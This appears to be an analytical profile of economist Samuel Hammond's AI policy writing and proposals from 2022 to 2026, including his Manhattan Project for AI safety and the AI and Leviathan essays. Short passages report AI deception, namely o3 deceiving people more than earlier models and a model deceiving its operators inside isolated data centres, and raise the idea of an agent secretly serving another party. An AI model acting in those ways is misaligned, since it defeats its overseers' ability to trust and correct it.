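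The technology investor Balaji Srinivasan called *Before the flood* a good piece on 10 December, but thought that Hammond "doesn't go far enough". Srinivasan argued that members of the establishment aren't chosen for their skill with numbers, and that a four-year election cycle is too slow for reacting to daily advances. "We're asking priests to steer a rocket ship," he wrote. State capacity was one of Hammond's old subjects, but Srinivasan doubted that the people in charge could manage the disruption well, as Hammond hoped they would.

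Hammond looked back on the essay in *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators*, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in February 2026. He recalled that it had seemed obvious to him that a tsunami was coming, but that most people were dismissive of language models, like beachgoers who carry on as before when the sea suddenly draws back. Writing from the time partly supports him. In December 2022 Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that the world had not yet realised how powerful ChatGPT was. But he also wrote that it was not converging on AGI, so even someone who saw its power might not have expected the tsunami that Hammond did. The tsunami image is also darker than Hammond's own writing just after ChatGPT's release.

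By 2026 he was using Kurzweil's method on newer data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Hammond cited a doubling time of five to seven months for this length. A paper by University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that the growth only looked exponential and was really an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, and that it would level off soon. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the paper appeared. Hammond said these models were still on the exponential trend, which effectively debunked the paper.

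Even if one day's releases showed that progress had not yet plateaued, a plateau could still be coming, because exponential growth and an S-curve look alike at first. If task length starts at one hour and doubles every six months, it reaches 8 hours after a year and a half and 128 hours after three and a half years. On an S-curve with the same start and a ceiling of 100 hours, it reaches about 7.5 hours and 56 hours at those times.

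### From Niskanen to the Lincoln Network

Hammond wrote *Before the flood* and its sequel while he was at Niskanen. From the New World linked to the two essays in an episode that introduced him as the center's director of social policy. He then joined the Lincoln Network, a technology policy think tank, as senior economist, probably in early 2023. In its undated announcement, the Lincoln Network said TIME had "recently" counted him among the "wonks busy cooking up unconventional proposals", almost certainly referring to Ball's 2023 profile of Niskanen.

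The Lincoln Network hired Hammond to work on several subjects, including AI. It announced that he would study how AI and other disruptive technologies affect American institutions, along with state capacity and policy on science and innovation. His portfolio also included industrial policy and high-skilled immigration. He had already written about industrial policy and state capacity at Niskanen.

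The Lincoln Network changed its name to the Foundation for American Innovation in 2023. When the Future of Life Institute interviewed Hammond that year, he was a senior economist at the foundation, the same title he had held at Lincoln. The Cognitive Revolution said the foundation focused on bridging the cultures of Silicon Valley and Washington. Its website still has Lincoln's announcement of Hammond's hiring. The foundation also counts Lincoln's years as its own, since Hammond mentioned in 2025 that it had held a gala for its tenth anniversary the year before.

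### A break with welfare policy, or a continuation?

Hammond's work had centred on child benefits, poverty and social insurance for more than six years, but his new portfolio at the Lincoln Network included none of them.

Hammond's view of economic change suggests continuity between his work on welfare and his work on AI. He told the Center for Humane Technology that the Industrial Revolution came as a "package deal", an idea he connected with an old essay by Cowen. Free-market ideas helped to start it, and growth followed. But the new technologies also caused new kinds of harm, so governments built bureaucracies to protect public health and safety, and then welfare states to compensate people who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Hammond expects AGI to bring institutional changes on a similar scale in much less time. On this account, he turned to AI after years at Niskanen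 working on the institutions that industrialization had required.

Hammond gave this explanation about two years after he changed jobs, so hindsight may have shaped it, but he was already using the main idea at the time. In November 2022 he defended social insurance as compensation for people who lose from creative destruction, and in the sequel to *Before the flood* he described AI as another case of creative destruction, so he could take up AI without changing his theory of how economic progress hurts people.

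Daniel Barcay, one of the interviewers, objected to the idea of a package deal because people can make a transition go better or worse. Hammond replied that history is like surfing, where skill matters, but only once there is a wave to catch. He also recalled that Kevin Roberts, the president of the Heritage Foundation, was asked about superintelligence at the Foundation for American Innovation's anniversary gala. Roberts said he loved the idea of 10 per cent economic growth but, as a Christian conservative, did not want to become "post-human". Hammond's point was that people sometimes cannot have one without the other.

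The package deal also raises a problem for the policies Hammond promoted at Niskanen. If welfare states arose to deal with the effects of industrial technology, they may not suit an economy that runs on AI. He later discussed whether twentieth-century social democracy depends on twentieth-century technology in an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If it does, his theory of economic change could still hold after AGI arrives, even if the programmes he had used it to defend did not last.

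## AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, 2023 to 2026

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) launched its AI policy programme in April 2023, early in Hammond's time there. He was still a senior economist on 1 November 2024, according to *The Case for Trump and the Future of AI* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. By 5 February 2025 he was chief economist, according to the witness list in the House Science Committee's *The State of U.S. Science and Technology* (2025). FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) also lists him as director of AI policy. FAI renamed the programme on 2 November 2026, and his title became Super Intelligence (SI) Policy Director.

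In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond argued that the term "artificial intelligence" is too broad because it covers spam filters and chess engines as well as the latest models. He defined Super Intelligence as persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions" and may soon exceed people in every kind of thinking. He wrote that today's strongest models already qualify because they can work in large teams for weeks and find software flaws that people had missed for decades.

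This is less demanding than the common meaning of superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Readers who take the new name in that older sense will overestimate what FAI is claiming. Hammond also wrote of "true Super Intelligence", which he tied to the prospect of AI automating its own research.

Hammond borrowed his main argument for the change from the physicist Philip Anderson, who held that large collections of particles have properties nobody could predict from studying a few. Hammond thought that powerful AI similarly needs its own laws and concepts. One of his examples, an AI agent that works on a government system but secretly serves someone else, is a new kind of problem. Another, how to regulate humanoid robots without also regulating Roombas, looks more like ordinary legal drafting. He asked the administration and its successors not to confuse "any old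 algorithm" with Super Intelligence. But FAI also released a browser extension that changes "AI" to "SI" on every web page, including pages about ordinary algorithms such as spam filters.

### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Hammond made his first big proposal on AI in a May 2023 essay for Politico and expanded on it a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Over two years, forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their predicted date for "weak" AGI, which would match a typical college graduate on most tasks, from about 2040 to 2026. Hammond thought normal government rule-making was too slow for that timeline.

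Hammond wanted the government to compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and do safety research together. The government would also build its own data centres, some cut off from outside networks, where companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. Academics could study the inner workings of large models, and federal agencies could train their own models without exposing sensitive data.

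Hammond proposed three tiers of research, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. In the first, companies could freely build products on existing models. In the second, anyone developing a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to tell the government, accept outside audits and keep the model's internal parameters private. In the third, the largest training runs could take place only in government data centres. The computing power used in training could mark the boundaries between tiers, but officials would have to lower the thresholds as training became more efficient. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Wright and Hammond, 2023) is a conversation between Hammond and the journalist Robert Wright, and its contents list summarises Hammond's position as letting plug-ins proliferate for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5.

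Hammond wanted the government to train AI models far more powerful than companies could afford, including some it had reason to think were dangerous, so that it would know what was coming years in advance. He did not want to pause AI research. GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, while the original Manhattan Project cost about $24 billion in today's money, 120 times as much. He admitted that his project might produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, but preferred to find that out under controlled conditions. If AI was as hard to control as the pessimists believed, he wrote, "we're either dead anyway" or the project would provide solid evidence for shutting the research down.

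This leaves out a third possibility, that training a dangerous model years early could cause a disaster researchers would have learned to prevent given that time. Cutting off the network also doesn't stop a model from deceiving the people who run it, and deception was one of the behaviours Hammond wanted the project to test for.

Hammond had a stronger case for publicly funding interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that accounted for at least 80 per cent of their behaviour. He pointed out that companies were not racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that are easier to understand but perform worse.

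The phrase "Manhattan Project" was later also used for a race to build superintelligence. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) traces this usage to a congressional commission that in November 2024 proposed an all-out push to reach superintelligence before rival countries. When Daniel Barcay of the Center for Humane Technology said in 2025 that Hammond had called for a Manhattan Project for AI, Hammond replied that he had called for one for AI safety. He said he had criticised the idea of the government building AI in a laboratory at a "secret black site", which he thought would be very dangerous and slower than letting companies proceed.

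The correction is right that Hammond's purpose was to test powerful models, not to win a race. But his 2023 plan did include "top secret" government data centres for the riskiest work and training runs beyond anything in industry, so it partly resembled the laboratory he rejected in 2025.

### "AI and Leviathan"

Later in 2023 Hammond turned from the direct dangers of AI to its effects on government. He wrote three essays called *AI and Leviathan*, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. The Foundation for American Innovation published the first on 23 August.

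It opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. You might spot a lump on a friend's thyroid and catch the cancer early, but nobody would have any privacy. People could get used to nakedness, or they could line their walls and underwear with lead. Or the government could ban the glasses and create a powerful force of inspectors to find them. People could not simply agree to leave the glasses in a drawer, because each person gains from wearing them whatever the others do. Hammond had learned about this kind of collective action problem from Joseph Heath.

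Hammond called the glasses "barely a metaphor" for AI, which can already detect people in a room from disturbances in the wifi signal. He expected serious misuse to be rare, but thought a few dangerous people could bring about new rules for everyone, as 19 hijackers did at airports in 2001.

Hammond used the printing press as his historical precedent. In seventeenth-century England, cheap printing helped religious dissenters find each other and organise against the Church while Parliament was challenging the king. Controls on the press all but collapsed in 1643, during the Civil War. Hammond acknowledged that the war had many causes, and the press was by then about two centuries old. The precedent therefore supports the claim that information technology can help unsettle a state, but it is weak evidence of how quickly AI might do so.

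In the second essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation published on 28 August, Hammond explained why AI could strengthen both governments and citizens. He cited a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the US federal bureaucracy grew as railways and the telegraph made distant officials easier to monitor. AI makes monitoring much easier still. But constitutional rights restrict the government more than they restrict private companies, and companies adopt new technology faster. Hammond therefore expected liberal governments to lose power relative to the rest of society, and some governments to respond with totalitarian controls.

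In the third essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation published on 11 September, Hammond imagined what would happen if the US government hardly changed. In his scenario, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts in the 2030s, new drugs pile up at the Food and Drug Administration, and AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit. People turn to private arbitration, private regulators and gated towns. By about 2045 much of the country is lawless, and engineers in a free city are about to switch on a superintelligence that no government is strong enough to stop. Hammond argued that the order of the risks matters, because the early effects of AI could destroy the institutions needed to handle the later ones.

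His model for this change was Uber. He wrote that taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90 per cent to 10 per cent in five years, as companies with their own ratings and monitoring displaced a public licensing system. But Uber took over only one narrow function of government and still depends on public roads, police and courts. That is a much smaller change than private towns defending themselves against militias.

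Hammond's scenario also predicted AGI by 2029. Drawing on a forecast from the research group Epoch AI, he wrote that it would be possible by then to build a system "indistinguishable from humans on most tasks", at first very inefficiently. By November 2026 the strongest models could make major mathematical discoveries in an afternoon and work as agents for weeks at a time. With more than two years left, his date looked reasonable and perhaps too cautious.

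### The dispute over control

In his scenario, Hammond assumed that the largest models would be "eminently controllable". Aza Raskin, Barcay's co-host at the Center for Humane Technology, challenged this assumption in 2025. Raskin said that engineers must understand more about how aeroplanes work to build a more powerful one, but companies can build a more powerful AI without understanding how it works. He thought that models were becoming less controllable as they improved, and that the United States was therefore racing China to build something it did not know how to control.

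Hammond replied that the strongest language models were "vastly more aligned and controllable" than those of two or three years earlier. Raskin objected that o3, a recent OpenAI model, deceived people more than its predecessors had. Hammond did not think such problems were insurmountable, and expected that ordinary limits on what an AI system can access would address much of the problem. He was more worried about AI that obeys people who want to do harm. If a man told an agent to harass his former girlfriend and it complied, the harassment would be his fault rather than the result of a failure of control.

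Raskin's argument on the first point was stronger. A model that follows instructions well in conversation may behave differently when it works alone for days, and Hammond himself expected new training methods to "open up a whole host of other problems". Limits on access also have to work against systems that are good at finding software flaws. But Hammond's second point holds even if Raskin is right, because solving the control problem would not stop people from using AI against each other.

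### The narrow corridor

Hammond had promised a fourth *Leviathan* essay on how a government could adapt. He returned to that question in March 2025 in a paper with Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration, and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) takes its framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. On one side is a "despotic Leviathan", a state that crushes its citizens. On the other is an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights.

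A government could use AGI to watch everyone and to replace officials who might refuse an unjust order. If private groups adopted it first, they could overwhelm the government. Bullock and colleagues cited Hammond's 2018 paper on the free-market welfare state when they described how liberal governments had adapted to industrialisation.

They also warned that good software is not enough. In one field study, a tax department used a model that correctly identified fake companies, but follow-up was slow and inconsistent because the department had no clear process for acting on the results. A better model would not solve this problem of state capacity.

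Their boldest idea was that citizens might have "digital twins", AI models that know their views and could represent them in politics. They wrote that if a twin were right in 99 per cent of cases, it would seem reasonable to use it as a proxy. But small errors matter if they all favour the same side. If 1,000 citizens support a proposal by 503 to 497 and the twins misread ten of the supporters, it loses by 493 to 507. Twins built on the same model could easily share such a bias. Bullock and colleagues did list accuracy as a concern, along with manipulation and the loss of dignity in handing one's vote to a machine.

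Their remedies included privacy technology, human oversight of automated decisions and small-scale experiments with new forms of government. Most of these are too general for an agency to know where to start. Bullock put the dilemma more plainly in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group where he was a vice president. He wrote that governments that adopt AI too slowly will let bad actors outrun them, while those that adopt it too quickly risk surveillance and other abuses. The group's team pages also list Hammond, under his old title of senior economist at FAI.

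### The argument for Trump

In *The EA Case for Trump 2024*, Hammond tried to persuade effective altruists that Donald Trump would be the better president. Much of the essay is about drug development, housing and immigration, but he thought the response to AGI could matter more than all of these.

Hammond relied on the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party as part of an ideological movement. The dangers of AGI were still mostly theoretical, so few interest groups were demanding action on them. Hammond concluded that a party led by ideas would find it easier to respond. He expected Democrats to concentrate on bias and discrimination, and to protect groups such as teachers' unions from the reforms that AI would require. He also wrote that he had sat on the AI policy committee of Project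 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration, and that it took AGI and its risks seriously.

His main example was Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly, which he credited to libertarian economists rather than lobbyists. Trump's economic advisers had recommended faster vaccine production in September 2019, before the pandemic, which strengthens the example. But it is only one case, and technology companies can lobby Republicans too.

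Nathan Labenz interviewed Hammond for The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?* and gave his own reasons for not supporting Trump, including relations with China and Trump's approach to leadership. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Hammond had ignored factory farming and PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV/AIDS abroad.

A follow-up on the same forum, *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, compared the argument with events. As evidence that AI safety did not divide left from right, Hammond had cited a poll in which 69 per cent of voters, including 64 per cent of Republicans, supported Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Trump repealed the order as soon as he took office. The poll had measured the views of voters, but Hammond's argument depended on the views of the people who would run the government. The follow-up credited him with anticipating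 the administration's focus on China. Hammond conceded that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail", the bad end of the range of possible outcomes, but said it was "too soon to tell".

### Congress, chips and China

Hammond (2025), in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*, told the House science committee on 5 February 2025 that federal research money was producing less than it used to. He said that in 1980 the National Institutes of Health funded twice as many researchers under 40 as over 50. By 2025 it was awarding five times as many grants to those over 50, though he did not give a matching figure for the young. He also said lead scientists spent more than 40 per cent of their time on administration. He suggested moving money from universities to independent research organisations that give scientists several years of unconditional funding, and praised Trump's moves to end diversity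 requirements in grants.

Hammond called for export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, faster construction of power plants for data centres, and the release of government data for scientific models. He also wanted the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main body for testing models, to offer voluntary audits. He argued that an official seal of approval would help American models sell abroad.

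That was much milder than the compulsory disclosure and testing he had proposed in 2023. But later in 2025 he told the Center for Humane Technology that he still wanted "more rigorous oversight over AI labs", along with a "jubilee" on existing regulations in most other sectors. Barcay worried that this was a utopian way to let AI run roughshod over institutions. Hammond answered that, unlike utopians, he did not think he knew how the story would end. He wanted small experiments and quick feedback, but suddenly repealing most regulation would be a large change and hard to reverse.

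Hammond had hoped that DOGE, Elon Musk's effort to overhaul the federal government, would make some of the necessary changes, but by the time of the interview he called it "a huge mixed bag". He defended its less visible work on outdated systems, and said that staff at the health department could not share files with each other.

Hammond based his case for chip controls on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had nearly caught up with American ones. He reasoned that if the two countries were so close in technical skill, America's lead depended on having more computing power. Critics could draw the opposite conclusion, since DeepSeek made this progress while controls were already in force. Both views can be right if controls limit how many powerful systems China can train and run but don't prevent it from building a good one. Hammond also warned that the hardware advantage would shrink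 unless the United States built more power plants.

Hammond and Farrell Gregory wrote *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay that *American Affairs* published on 20 May 2026. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Updates from the AI Team*, the essay is about how China coordinates its industrial policy for AI and the relations between the central government, provinces and cities.

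Hammond also kept writing for Second Best. His profile at the Foundation for American Innovation lists *Time to Take AI Consciousness Seriously*, from 27 May 2026, and *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, from 12 August. In the first essay, he returned to the philosophy of mind, an early interest.
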